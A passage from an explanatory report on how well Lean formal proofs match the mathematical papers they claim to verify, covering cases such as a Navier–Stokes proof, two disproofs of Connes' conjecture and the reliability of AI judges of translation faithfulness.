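$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_m \le C_m \|F\|_{m+4}, \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_m \le K_m \|F\|_{m+5},$$

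where $C_m$ and $K_m$ are constants. Lean's version is weaker because it needs control over one more derivative of $F$.

The paper's version still looks correct. Its argument breaks $F$ into waves with frequencies $k$ on a two-dimensional grid and ends with a sum of terms of size $1/(1+|k|)^3$. This sum is finite because any power above 2 is enough in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses the power 4, which is higher than necessary.

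The second mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the difference between two flows, while the Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place. Neither bound follows easily from the other. The Lean argument also uses a simpler fact in place of a published theorem that the paper cites.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other paper, because Lean has checked the theorem but not the intermediate results as the paper states them. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

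*Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reports that Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, considers mistakes in stating a problem serious but worries less about such differences in the argument if the result still holds. This is a good reply for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but it is less helpful to a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate, which Lean has not checked.

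Formal proof checking also doesn't help a reader understand why the theorem is true. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified, but compares this to trusting an authority. He argues that mathematicians gain knowledge by questioning an argument until it convinces them, and a Lean certificate does not do this for them.

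### Two versions of Connes' conjecture

Mathematicians can also confuse two statements that share a name, even when no translation is involved. In 1982, Alain Connes published a conjecture about groups, which are systems of elements, such as rotations, that we can combine and undo. Mathematicians can build an algebra from an infinite group, but the algebra may lose some information about the group. Connes conjectured that the algebra still determines the group if the group satisfies two technical conditions.

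OpenAI announced a disproof on 1 August 2026. Zhou (2026) independently found another, presented in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and had a draft by 27 July. Each disproof gives different groups with the same algebra. OpenAI's basic example changes one of the two parts that make up the group, so that one group has elements of order four and the other has none. (An element has order four if it takes four applications to get back to the start.) Zhou keeps both parts and changes how one acts on the other.

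The two results support each other, but they are not fully independent evidence because both use the same general principle. Zhou used Lean for only selected parts of the argument. Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as meeting both of Connes' conditions, as a counterexample must.

Connes' original conjecture is therefore false. But mathematicians also study a narrower version, which covers only higher-rank lattices, a class of groups that come from geometry. The counterexamples do not settle that version, so "Connes' conjecture is false" has been proved only for the original version.

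### How well models detect unfaithful translations

OpenAI's October release included 290 results with Lean code. Xena found that for about 38 of them, or 13 percent, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that all the code covered the main theorems. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code.

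For the rest, someone still has to check that the code matches the paper. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the formal statements. A month later, Xena reported that many of the results still hadn't been checked this way, but saw no reason to expect the checks to fail.

Translation errors occur even in careful projects. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that translated 20 papers on optimization into Lean, with automated checks of meaning along the way. All the resulting projects compiled without gaps. Reviewers then judged 473 of the 494 formal statements (96 percent) faithful. The other 21 had problems such as missing assumptions or altered claims, which the researchers corrected. The papers averaged about 25 statements each, so if the errors were random, only about one paper in three would have had none.

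Language models can find some of these errors. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that accepts a translation only if it compiles in Lean and two models from different developers, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both rate it faithful. The method agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 91.5 percent of cases. It rarely accepted an unfaithful statement, but it rejected some faithful ones. Rejecting a faithful translation creates some extra work, which is less serious than accepting an unfaithful one and possibly putting a false claim into circulation.

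When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra about the two estimates in the Navier–Stokes proofs, it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes. However, they had told it which estimate to examine and that they suspected a problem, so these two successes don't show how many mismatches it would find in a whole paper.

Model judges have also missed errors on a large scale. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the work of checking that the translations were faithful. Hales lists the project among the year's milestones, but Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who disagreed. Meta had reported translating 56 percent of the target statements in one book, but one user, Jack McCarthy, looked through them and could not find one without a fatal error. The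 critics examined particular books, so their findings do not give an error rate for all 26.

Another method is to translate the Lean code back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that the second translation may also be unfaithful, and that someone still has to compare the two texts.

Some tools reduce the judgement needed. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, which looks for the Lean counterpart of each definition, lemma and theorem in a paper. Ordinary software then checks whether each proof is complete, including everything it depends on. Whether a Lean statement means the same thing as its counterpart in the paper is a separate question.

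Even for a single theorem, it can be hard to tell whether the right statement was checked. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification in 2026. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the formal theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

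Buzzard considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The theorem is that the list of groups is complete. If a wrong definition replaced a sporadic group with something else, the real group would be missing, the statement would be false, and Lean should reject every attempt to prove it. A proof doesn't provide this evidence when a theorem has an accidental extra condition, because the condition may only make the theorem easier to prove.
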